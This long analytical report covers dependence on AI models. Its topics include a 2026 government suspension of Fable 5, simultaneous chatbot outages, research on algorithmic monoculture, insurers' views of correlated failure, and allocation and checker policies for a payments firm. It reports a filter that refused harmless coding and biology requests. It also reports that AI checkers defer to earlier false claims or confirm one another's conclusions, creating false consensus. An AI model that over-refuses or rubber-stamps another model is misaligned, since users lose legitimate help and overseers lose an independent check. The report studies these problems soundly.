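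Companies that offered Fable 5 through their own products had to withdraw it too. GitHub (2026) suspended it in Copilot, a coding assistant, and told users that Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 still worked. Vercel, which runs a router that gives developers access to many companies' models, told them it did not know if or when Fable 5 would return (*Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*).

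Access came back in stages. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, between 18 and 19 days after the suspension. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud waited a little longer.

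When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had added a filter against the technique in the Amazon report. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the model had become more restricted, including on basic biology questions. A firm that had tested Fable 5 in June therefore had reason to test it again in July.

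### What happened to customers

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. In its complaint, Legion called the harm from the shutdown "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion also said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), but the model was shut down anyway. The UK AI Security Institute lost access while it was still evaluating the models.

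Many other customers could switch to Opus 4.8, which belongs to the same family and was already available on the same services. Anthropic later decided to send blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which suggests that it was an adequate substitute for much of the work. It may not have been adequate for all of it, as Legion's complaint suggests, although Legion is suing over its losses and so has a reason to stress them.

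The order applied to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the government feared what they could do. A firm that always uses the most capable model therefore relies on the one most likely to be restricted this way. Changing supplier does not remove the risk. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. A slightly older or weaker model from any supplier may be a safer fallback against such an order.

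A restriction on the supplier, by contrast, can rule out all of its models at once. In February 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which barred the Defense Department and its partners from using any of the company's products, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* explains. They could not have used Opus as a fallback for another Claude model.

### When rival models fail on the same morning

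On 3 September 2026, Claude, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok all had outages. Individual outages are common, but it is unusual for all three services to go down at once, as Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, points out. The companies' own statements and status pages, as reported by WIRED, by Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) and, for Anthropic's explanation, by Gizmodo's *All the major AI chatbots are experiencing outages right now*, give these details:

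| Service | Start (Pacific time) | Resolved | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 am | 9:16 am | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 6:30 am | 10:05 am | An outage at a data centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT | 7:43 am | 9:55 am | A routing error |

The Claude and Grok outages may have had a common cause. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok and the Memphis data centre, apologised to unnamed "compute partners" affected by the outage there. Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all computing capacity at the company's Colossus 1 data centre, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. But Anthropic has not said whether the Memphis outage caused its own. OpenAI gave a separate explanation, and Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare reported no outages on their networks that day.

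The cause made little difference to customers. Duke University's IT department offers its staff and students both OpenAI's services and Claude, and Duke OIT's *AI* (2026) reported problems with both on the same morning. A firm that used Claude, with Grok as its fallback, would have had no working model for much of the morning.

The fallback that worked in June would have failed too. The affected models included Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6, according to the copy of Anthropic's status updates in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). Opus 4.8 was one of the last two to recover. Anthropic's list did not include its smaller Sonnet and Haiku models, although WIRED reports that Sonnet 5 seemed to have brief trouble later. 9to5Google's *It's not just you; ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down* notes that Google never reported an official Gemini outage, although user complaints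 rose.

### How much downtime a second model removes

Suppose a model is available 99.5% of the time. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so on average the model is down for

0.005 × 720 = 3.6 hours

If a second model is equally reliable and its outages are unrelated to the first one's, both are down for

0.005² × 720 = 0.018 hours ≈ 1 minute

Suppose instead that a tenth of each model's outages strike both at once, as in the beta-factor model. The time with neither model available is then

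(0.1 × 0.005 × 720) + (0.9 × 0.005)² × 720 ≈ 0.36 + 0.01 hours ≈ 22 minutes

| Arrangement | Average time a month with no model |
|---|---|
| One model | 3.6 hours |
| Two models, unrelated outages | 1 minute |
| Two models, a tenth of outages shared | 22 minutes |
| Two models, half of outages shared | 1.8 hours |

When a tenth of outages are shared, adding a third model that is exposed to the same shared outages would save less than another minute. A third model on separate infrastructure would help much more. The 22 minutes is an average, and the firm might instead lose both models for three hours about once every eight months.

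The calculation assumes that the firm switches models instantly. If the first model has four outages a month and staff take 15 minutes to notice each one and switch, the firm loses an hour a month. Automatic switching is faster but depends on a router, and a router that is down 0.1% of the time adds about 43 minutes of downtime a month, roughly twice as much as the joint outages.

Many outages are only partial, so the firm should also check what a supplier counts as downtime. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reports that some users had errors on Claude models for three hours and 45 minutes on 16 July 2026, which is longer than the 3.6 hours in the example. In Copilot, the trouble with Fable 5 lasted about four and a half hours, but GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) reports that only 1.4% of requests to it failed on average. At a steady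 rate of use, a complete outage of about four minutes would cause as many failures. The failure rate reached 31% at its worst, but Copilot's other models were not significantly affected, so users could avoid the problem by switching to them.

None of these figures allows for an event like the June suspension. At 99.5% availability, a model would take about ten years to accumulate as much downtime as Fable 5 had in those 18 or 19 days. No one could have predicted the suspension from a supplier's record of past outages.

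### Choosing a fallback

The events of June and September call for different fallbacks. When one model is withdrawn or faulty, the firm can switch to a weaker model from the same family. This is easy because the account, the software connection and often the instructions can stay the same. A failure or ban that affects the whole supplier requires a model from another company on another cloud. Rivals may rent computers from each other, so the firm should ask both suppliers which data centres they depend on as part of its audit of hidden dependence.

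A firm that can't tolerate losing every outside supplier could also keep an open-weight model on its own computers. No supplier can switch that copy off, but the firm has to maintain the computers, and the model may make more errors.

The fallback has to work on the firm's real tasks. Suppose the payments firm gives all 1,000 monthly decisions to model A and then loses A for 18.5 days. About 620 decisions would need another model. If B handles them at its usual 3% error rate, compared with A's 2%, the firm will have about six extra errors. But if nobody has tested B with the firm's instructions, and it misreads them and gets 30% of the payments wrong, it would make about 185 errors, more than the 150 that would ruin the firm. Stopping all payments might do less harm than using an untested fallback.

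The easiest way to keep a fallback ready is to use it regularly. Giving B 50 of the 1,000 payments each month would add only about half an error a month. If B were getting 30% of them wrong, about 15 of the 50 would be wrong, and the firm would notice quickly. Fifty payments are too few to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 3% one, so the firm still needs to test B on a larger set of past payments.

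The fallback also needs enough capacity. During the September outage, some people speculated that users leaving Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT, according to ITPro. OpenAI blamed a routing error and did not confirm this, but many firms may well turn to the same fallback at once. A firm with heavy traffic should check how many requests per minute its fallback supplier will accept from it, and pay for reserved capacity if the normal limit is too low.

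Extra work can also concentrate risk in the fallback. Suppose the payments firm normally divides its decisions equally among A, B and C, and A is unavailable for a month. If B and C take 500 decisions each, both exceed the limit of about 440, above which one fault would probably ruin the firm. If staff decide 200 of the payments, B and C take 400 each, and the firm would usually survive a fault in one of them.

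### Switching, waiting or asking a person

Software that calls a model should distinguish a brief failure from a withdrawal. In September, Claude users got messages that the service was overloaded, and trying again later was reasonable. In June, the developer Simon Willison got a 404 ("not found") error after his last successful request to Fable 5, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order*. A program that kept retrying would have waited for weeks. Software should retry an overloaded model a few times, but alert staff and follow the fallback plan as soon as a model can't be found.

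That plan should send only some tasks to the weaker model. For each type of task, the firm can compare the cost of extra errors with the cost of delay. Using B instead of A raises the chance of a wrong decision by one percentage point, which costs $100 on average on a $10,000 payment if the whole sum is lost. If the supplier charges $20 for each day the payment is late, waiting costs less as long as A returns within five days. Waiting therefore makes sense during a three-hour outage but not during a suspension of nearly three weeks. Since the firm won't know at the start how long A will be unavailable, it should set a time limit after which B takes over.

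Other tasks should go to people. On a $2 million payment, the extra expected loss from using B is $20,000, far more than an hour of an employee's time costs. Salaries can't wait, so B could prepare the payroll and a manager could approve it. A change to a supplier's bank details is rarely urgent and can be disastrous if wrong, so the firm can hold such changes until A returns or someone has phoned the supplier.

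The firm should write these choices into the router as a separate rule for each type of task. If it sets one fallback for everything, the $2 million payment will go to B along with the routine ones. The router should also record every switch, so that staff know which decisions the weaker model made. Backup models that hold payment credentials permanently add exposure, so staff should issue B's credentials for A's payments only when the switch happens and withdraw them afterwards.

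A company may also need to block a model that still works. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* that export controls can extend to autonomous agents and to any system that automatically sends requests to a restricted model. If foreign employees can reach the model through such a system, even indirectly, the company may be breaking the rules. Staff should therefore be able to remove a model from every router and fallback list at once, including lists that would otherwise switch back to it automatically when it becomes available again.

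## When many organisations choose the same model

A firm's choice of model can also harm people outside the firm who had no say in it. If most employers screen applications with the same model, an applicant it misjudges may struggle to find work anywhere. If most banks assess loans with the same model, one fault can damage them all at once. Researchers call this reliance on one model algorithmic monoculture.

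### Two firms and one ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that monoculture can lead to worse decisions even when the shared model has no fault. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate than its own judgement but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked applicant still available.

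Suppose there are three applicants. One is outstanding, and the firms don't mind which of the other two they get. In the Mallows model, one of the standard models of ranking that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the probability of each possible ranking is proportional to

φ^(−d)

where d is the number of pairs of applicants in the wrong order and φ measures accuracy. If φ is 2 for each firm's own judgement and 2.2 for the algorithm, a firm puts the best applicant first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. A firm's chance of hiring her depends on what both firms do:

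| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses its own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 43.8% | 46.3% |
| Firm uses its own judgement | 43.1% | 44.2% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it and end up at 43.8%, although they would have reached 44.2% if both had relied on their own judgement.

If the firms share a ranking, they both miss the best applicant whenever it puts her last, which happens 12.4% of the time. If they rank separately, they both miss her only when the first firm to hire passes her over and the second then makes its own mistake. That happens 11.6% of the time, even though each separate ranking is less accurate.

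Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under two conditions:

- E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0, where π and σ are independent, equally accurate rankings, and π₁ and π₂ are the values of the applicants that π puts first and second. In words, when two rankings disagree about who is best, each one's first choice is still better on average than its second.
- The firm that hires second does better, on average, if the firm that hired first used a less accurate ranking.

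The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the firms. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses this algorithm prefers its own ranking. The proof then improves the algorithm until that firm is indifferent between the two. At that point, two firms that share the algorithm each do only as well as a firm that uses its own ranking against a rival with the algorithm. By the second condition, that firm would do better if its rival also used its own ranking, so two firms sharing the algorithm would both gain if they both gave it up. A slight further improvement makes the algorithm the better choice for each firm, but both would still do better if neither used it.

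The loss is often small, and in the worked case it occurs only if the algorithm puts the best applicant first between about 59% and 62% of the time. Below that range, one firm does better by keeping its own ranking, and above it, both gain from sharing. In an example with three firms, Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate that each gets a value of 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another example, with two firms, the loss is about 4%. Sharing makes no difference under one common model of ranking, but under another, with 15 applicants, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its rival.

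Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when each firm chooses the ranking that is best for itself, the firms together get at least half of the greatest total value they could have achieved. This holds for any number of firms and rankings, provided that no applicant has a negative value and that each ranking is more likely to put two applicants in the right order than the wrong one. A ranking that is biased against some applicants can fail the second condition, which weakens or removes the guarantee. Even when the guarantee holds, it allows losses of up to half, so the small losses in the examples are better evidence that the effect is usually modest.

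All these results depend on organisations competing for the same people. An employer or a lender may lose when a rival uses the same model, because the rival can take a good applicant that both would have chosen. The payments firm doesn't face this competition, so it loses nothing when another firm uses the same model to approve its own invoices.

### People whom every system rejects

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, considered the applicants instead of the firms. They measure how far systems fail the same people with the ratio

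H = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes were independent, 0.1% of qualified applicants would be rejected by all three. If the actual figure is 2%, H is 2% divided by 0.1%, or 20.

To test whether shared data raises this ratio, the researchers trained simple models on German credit records and US census data. The models for different tasks learned either from the same people's records or from different people's. Sharing records generally raised H but left the models' error rates almost unchanged, so a regulator who checked only each system's accuracy would have seen little difference. The systems' failures also overlapped more when measured by individual than by racial group, so comparing groups could miss people whom every system rejects.

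Sharing a model gave mixed results. The researchers compared image classifiers built on CLIP, a large general-purpose model, with classifiers trained from scratch. Contrary to their expectation, those trained from scratch failed on the same images more often. They suggest that CLIP's much broader training data kept its classifiers from learning the peculiarities of one small dataset. Among classifiers built on a shared model, those that left it unchanged and added only a final layer had the most failures in common. These models are small and old by current standards, and none was used to screen real job applicants.

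### Why applicants can still gain

A shared algorithm doesn't necessarily leave more people without work. In the labour market that Peng and Garg (2023) describe in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, firms have a fixed number of jobs and fill them all, so sharing an algorithm changes which applicants miss out but not how many.

When firms judge applicants separately, an applicant needs only one firm to rate them highly. If there are many firms and extreme errors are rare enough, the best applicants almost always get a high rating from at least one firm, and together the firms hire nearly all of them. When firms share one estimate, they all underrate the same good applicants and overrate the same weaker ones, so they hire worse people on average.

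But applicants who get offers everywhere can choose among them. In Peng and Garg's model, everyone hired under monoculture gets their first choice of firm, so applicants are better off on average. Some strong applicants are more likely to get their favourite job but also more likely to get none. The model does not cover racial or other biases that a shared algorithm could spread to every employer.

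Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with 20 language models, 60 real résumés and 30 job descriptions. In the simplest version, every firm had the same vacancy and interviewed the quarter of applicants whom its model rated highest. If 20 firms had chosen at random, the share of applicants with no interview would have been

0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.3%

When each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview, as many as if only five or six firms had chosen applicants independently at random. If all 20 firms had used one model, 75% of applicants would have got no interview, because every firm would have interviewed the same quarter.

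Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case the models were right to agree. The simulation also let every firm interview the same people, with no limit on how many jobs one person could take. When the researchers instead had 60 applicants compete for 30 jobs, the results matched Peng and Garg's prediction that applicants who found jobs would get ones they liked better when all firms used the same model.

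Among the arrangements that used language models, the firms did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model. They did best when each used a recent model from one of five companies, even though those models agreed more often than randomly chosen ones. Accuracy seems to have mattered more than diversity in this test.

Sharing a model also made it less useful to apply to many firms. An applicant who applied to 30 firms instead of one was about seven times as likely to find a job if firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely if they all used the same model. This hurts people whom the model underrates. It also reduces the advantage of people who are able to make many applications.

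### Training models that fail on different people

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies mathematically whether a developer could supply every employer with an accurate model without having them all reject the same people. It considers models that make yes-or-no decisions.

Suppose a training run has a probability q of producing a model that wrongly rejects a particular applicant. If k employers use models trained on separate samples of data, the probability that all k reject her is q^k. With q at 20% and three employers, this is 0.8%. If the employers' models must all learn from the same dataset, the result depends on what causes the error.

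Some errors come from chance during training, such as the random values with which a model starts. Training again on the same data can then produce a model that accepts her. Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for a training method that is stable in a particular sense: if the random choices stay the same and only the data sample changes, the decision about her changes with a probability of at most ρ. When q is below one half, the probability that all k models reject her is then at most

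(2q + √ρ)^k

for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of the possible datasets. If q is 10% and ρ is 1%, for example, three models would all reject her at most 2.7% of the time on at least nine datasets in ten.

Other errors occur because the dataset contains nobody like her, and adding more models cannot correct those. If her group makes up a share p of the population, a sample of n people misses it with probability (1 − p)^n. For a group that makes up 0.1% of the population, this probability is 37% with 1,000 people and 0.7% with 5,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case a developer can make such shared failures rarer only by collecting more data.

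A developer that cannot get more data may do better to split what it has between two models. Under fairly strict assumptions, two models trained on separate halves can fail together less often than one model trained on all the data fails. Each is likely to be less accurate than the single model, so the developer would give up some accuracy to avoid joint failures.

A firm that rents a language model can't divide the developer's training data, but it can base its second opinion on different information. If a résumé omits the experience that would qualify an applicant, three models reading it will probably all reject her, while a short work test might show that she can do the job.

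### Safer firms and a more fragile economy

Spreading work among models reduces the variance of one firm's losses, as portfolio theory shows, but it can also make firms fail together. Wolf Wagner made this point about banks in *Diversification at Financial Institutions and Systemic Crises* (2010). A bank that holds more kinds of assets is less likely to fail. But if other banks do the same, they all hold similar assets, and a loss large enough to ruin one is likely to ruin the rest.

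Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) argued in *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* that a regulator may want banks to diversify in different ways from one another. This matters most when the harm from bank failures grows faster than the number of failures. If one bank fails, others can take over its customers, but not if they are all failing too.

The same trade-off would arise among three copies of the payments firm if a fault in a model affects all of its users. The table gives the monthly risks of ruin:

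| Arrangement | One firm's risk, faults separate | Risk that all three fail, faults separate | One firm's risk, 30% common | Risk that all three fail, 30% common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All use model A | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Each uses a different model | 1% | 0.0001% | 1% | 0.30% |
| Each divides its work among A, B and C | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.31% | 0.31% |

If the models fail independently and each of the three firms uses a different one, all three firms are ruined together in one month out of a million. If each firm instead divides its work among the three models, it is much safer, but simultaneous faults in any two models ruin all three firms, which makes a joint collapse about 300 times as likely.

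Even so, society is worse off only if losing all three firms at once does more than about 100 times as much harm as losing one. That could be true of banks or hospitals but probably not of three ordinary companies. If 30% of faults are common to all the models, dividing the work hardly changes the risk of joint collapse, because a common fault ruins all three firms either way.

Firms that all choose the strongest model start from the first row of the table, not the second. For them, dividing the work among three models reduces both risks. If every firm split its work equally between A and B, that would not reduce both risks, because a fault in either model would probably ruin them all. Firms could easily settle on the same pair, because in tests by Wang, White and colleagues, two well-chosen models did almost as well on average as any larger set.

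With more good models available, firms could be safe both individually and together. If one firm used A, B and C and another used D, E and F, each would have a 0.03% monthly risk of ruin. If the two sets of models had separate faults, both firms would be ruined in the same month about once every 11 million months.

### What financial authorities and insurers advise

In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that relying on a few AI providers could create risks for the whole financial system, especially if firms could not switch providers quickly. It also warned that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, published a report on monitoring the use of AI in finance, including dependence on outside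 suppliers. It found that many authorities were still at an early stage of this monitoring and lacked data.

The insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI Resilience Challenge* on 23 November 2026. It distinguishes concentration, in which organisations depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure, from correlation, in which separate systems fail alike because they share data, design or ways of making decisions. Correlation is harder to detect because every system may still be running. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) says the first sign of correlated failure could be similar complaints or lawsuits at unrelated companies. The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) warns that such failures could spread across whole industries.

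The report sorts AI risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread. The zones range from limited losses that existing insurance can in principle cover to systemic losses whose causes and size are almost impossible to determine in advance. The report recommends that firms trace their dependence on AI beyond their direct suppliers, limit what AI systems may do, and test whether they can override those systems or switch to alternatives. It suggests that governments may have to share the cost of the largest losses with insurers, as some do for terrorism and natural disasters.

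The report relies on expert opinion. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that the researchers interviewed 50 people, 36 of them Zurich executives, and did not measure how often systemic failures happen or what they cost. The report's main example of a shared dependence, the faulty security update that disabled about 8.5 million computers in 2024, did not involve AI. Zurich's *How to navigate a safe AI transformation* also describes systemic AI risks as the hardest to measure.

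Insurers have a direct interest in whether failures are correlated. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and almost never more than $25 million. If one fault causes them all, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average annual payout is the same, but the second pattern could bankrupt the insurer.

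Insurers can limit their losses from an earthquake by covering buildings in many regions. But flaws in widely used AI models may cause losses in many industries and countries at once, according to a white paper from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, described in Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. The paper advises reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, to treat AI as a danger to the whole market and limit the total they could owe from it, the Royal Gazette reports. Another broker, Lockton Re, and the AI insurance company Armilla want underwriters to check how many of their clients depend on the same models, Asia Insurance Review reports.

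If the payments firm's insurer caps the total it will pay for one event across all customers, the firm could lack full cover when a fault hits everyone. It should ask whether its policy has such a cap. The Zurich report lists higher premiums, lower limits and new exclusions as early signs that AI risks are becoming uninsurable. In August 2026, however, insurers including QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies applied to AI, not adding exclusions, according to a Reuters report that Cueto cites.

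### Harms that one firm has little reason to prevent

Firms have some reason to choose different models. A firm that keeps working while its rivals are down can win their customers. Under Kleinberg and Raghavan's first condition, a firm prefers its own ranking to an equally accurate one that its rival uses. But the advantage of being different may not outweigh even a modest gain in accuracy from the popular model.

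An employer that wrongly rejects a good applicant loses one possible employee. If 19 other employers reject her for the same reason, she may lose her career, but the first employer loses no more than before. That employer usually can't see the others' decisions either, so it has neither the information nor the incentive to correct the pattern.

The same is true of joint collapse. Suppose most firms use A, B and C, and that D, E and F are equally robust but make five more errors a month. At $1,000 an error, a payments firm that switched to D, E and F would pay about $5,000 a month, and its own risk of ruin would stay at 0.03%. The benefit would go to the suppliers, employees and customers who would otherwise lose several firms at once.

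Each new user also makes a popular model more attractive to attackers, and each firm that chooses the same fallback leaves less spare capacity for the others during an outage. A single firm adds only slightly to either problem, so it has little reason to choose differently.

A firm also doesn't gain much by reporting a fault. If the payments firm discovers that model A misreads a new type of invoice, it can send those invoices to staff and say nothing. A warning would take time, might embarrass the firm and would help its competitors. A financial regulator or an insurer that covers hundreds of the model's users would have good reason to pass the warning on, but they can do so only if the firm tells them.

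## Writing and testing an allocation policy

The payments firm can't control how many other organisations rely on model A, but it can decide how far it relies on A itself. An allocation policy sets out which model handles each type of task, who checks the answer, and what happens when a model fails. The firm has five main options:

| Policy | What speaks for it | Cost | Danger it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
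| Give everything to A | Fewest errors without a check, and only one model to secure | None beyond A's price | One fault, compromise or outage affects every payment |
| Split equally among A, B and C | One model's fault doesn't ruin the firm, and no staff are needed | About 10 more errors a month | Common faults, and three models for an attacker to target |
| Limit each model to 40% of the stakes | Keeps most work with the better models and covers every type of task | About 8 more errors a month | Common faults, and sometimes a fault in A or B alone |
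| A decides and B checks | Halves ordinary errors and reveals a fault in A | A second model call for each payment and about 30 staff reviews a month | Mistakes that both models make, and staff who defer to A |
| A, B and C must agree before an irreversible act | Fewest errors, and an attacker must control all three | Two extra calls for each act and about 54 reviews per 1,000 | Mistakes that all three make, and one faulty model can block everything |

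The firm can combine these policies. For example, B could check every payment, and C could also check the few that the firm could never recover.

### A decides and B checks

Suppose A and B each judge every payment without seeing the other's answer, and staff settle any disagreement, always correctly for now. A mistake then passes unnoticed only when both models make it. The formula that Gorbett and colleagues use for shared errors gives the probability:

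p_A p_B + φ √(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

The first part is the overlap if the models' errors are unrelated, and the second is the extra overlap from their correlation, φ. A errs on 2% of payments and B on 3%. With a correlation of 0.4, close to the 0.39 in the firm's test, the result is

0.0006 + 0.4 × 0.0239 ≈ 0.0102

About 10 wrong decisions a month therefore pass unnoticed, compared with 20 if A works alone. If the errors were independent, only 0.6 would pass. The number of disputes for staff to settle is

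20 + 30 − (2 × 10) = 30

A is wrong in 10 of them and B in 20.

The firm could use a second copy of A as the checker instead. Begin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model, which gives

0.0004 + 0.68 × 0.0196 ≈ 0.0137

About 14 errors would pass, so even a copy catches some of A's ordinary mistakes.

The difference is much larger in a month with a fault. If A alone has a fault, it gets 300 payments wrong, but B still makes only about 30 errors. So at most 30 of A's errors can pass, far fewer than the 150 the firm can survive, and disputes rise from about 30 a month to at least 270. If the firm used a second copy of A instead of B, the copy would have the same fault, and at a correlation of 0.68 about 233 errors would pass. That would ruin the firm unless it noticed the rise in disputes in time.

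The firm can automate the alarm by having the system stop A whenever A and B disagree on six or more payments in a day. With 50 payments a day, they normally disagree on one or two. This rule would cause a false alarm about once a year. If A developed a fault, the rule would fail to catch it on the day it begins only about three times in 1,000.

A common fault that makes A and B misjudge the same 300 payments would not set off the alarm. If 30% of faults are common and all of them have this effect, the monthly risk of ruin, including separate faults in the same month, is

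0.3% + 0.007² ≈ 0.3% + 0.005% ≈ 0.3%

If a common fault instead made A and B err on unrelated payments, only about 90 errors would pass and the firm would survive. It would be ruined, on average, only if the correlation during the fault exceeded about 0.29.

The next table compares the policies when 30% of faults are common to every model and affect the same decisions. It assumes that staff settle every dispute correctly and that the system has no automatic stop.

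| Policy | Average errors a month | Average disputes a month | Chance of ruin in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | 22.8 | 0 | 1% |
| Equal split | 32.7 | 0 | 0.31% |
| No model above 40% | 30.7 | 0 | 0.47% |
| A decides, a copy of A checks | about 16 | about 14 | 1% |
| A decides, B checks | about 11 | about 33 | 0.3% |
| A, B and C must agree on every payment | 3 to 11 | about 60 | 0.3% |

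Having B check A protects the firm from ruin about as well as the equal split does and produces a third of the errors. It is also worth its cost for most firms. Compared with using A alone, it prevents nearly 12 errors a month. If an error costs $1,000 and each check costs $1, the policy saves money even ignoring the risk of ruin, as long as settling a dispute costs less than about $320.

The equal split is still useful when nobody is available to settle disputes. Outages also disrupt it less, because the checker policy needs both models to be running. If each is available 99.5% of the time, at least one is down for about seven hours a month, roughly twice as long as A alone.

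### If B is much weaker

Suppose B errs on 20% of payments instead of 3% but still repeats half of A's 20 mistakes. Ten errors still pass unnoticed each month, but staff have 200 disputes to settle instead of 30, and A is right in 190 of them. Staff may reasonably conclude that B's objections aren't worth reading.

A weak checker also gives less protection when A has a fault. The number of errors that pass can't exceed the number B makes, so the maximum rises from 30 to 200. The firm is guaranteed to survive any fault in A only if B makes fewer than 150 errors a month, an error rate below 15%.

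These figures assume that B makes its own decision. A weak model that reviews A's answer may simply approve it. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tested how well models check advanced mathematics, found that Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify errors in stronger models' answers. If B approved everything, all 20 of A's ordinary errors would pass, and so would all 300 in a month with a fault.

### If staff defer to A

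In ordinary months A is right in two-thirds of its disputes with B, so staff may get used to siding with it. If they always do, the firm is back to 20 errors a month. In a month with a fault in A, up to 30 errors pass because B makes them too, and staff must settle at least 270 disputes. If they automatically side with A in a share d of these, the number of errors is about

30 + 270d

This exceeds 150 when d is above 44%. The chance of ruin then returns to 1%, the same as with no checker.

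People often defer this much. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. If the firm's staff were right in only 45.5% of disputes, about 177 errors would pass in a month when A had a fault.

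Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Half received advice from ChatGPT-4o with deliberate errors in three of six cases. They scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic accuracy than the doctors who received unaltered advice.

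People may become less careful as they review more requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. The researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous one, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison because it was promoting an automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose.

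In all these studies, people saw only one AI's answer. When two models disagree, staff know that at least one is wrong, which should make them more alert. The firm can help by hiding which model gave which answer and asking staff to decide before they see either. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance on AI advice. It adds that explanations can increase over-reliance, although they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. Staff should therefore see the invoice and the order before either model's reasoning.

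The number of disputes also matters, because people probably pay more attention to a few important decisions than to hundreds of small ones. Anthropic's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, though this may be partly because a plan contains more to object to. Automatically stopping A protects the firm even if staff defer completely, because a faulty A makes only about 15 errors on its first day.

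### Why B should not see A's answer

AI checkers can defer as well. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence. B may therefore be more likely to approve an invoice marked "approved by A". Reid and colleagues (2025) call this conformity bias and warn that agents can reinforce one another's errors and create a false consensus.

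*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes an earlier pilot in which a worker, a verifier and a director handled a task in turn. When the later agents could see the earlier conclusions, they only confirmed them. The firm should therefore give B only the invoice, the order and the supplier's record, and compare the two decisions with an ordinary program.

### Evidence on checkers from other families

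Most tests from 2025 and 2026 favour a checker from another family. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had models judge one another's answers to nine sets of problems, and measured the benefit of a checker as

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

For the payments firm, A is right on 98.0% of all payments and on 99.0% of the payments where B agrees with it, a gain of 1.0 percentage points. Using a second copy of A instead of B gives a gain of about 0.6 points.

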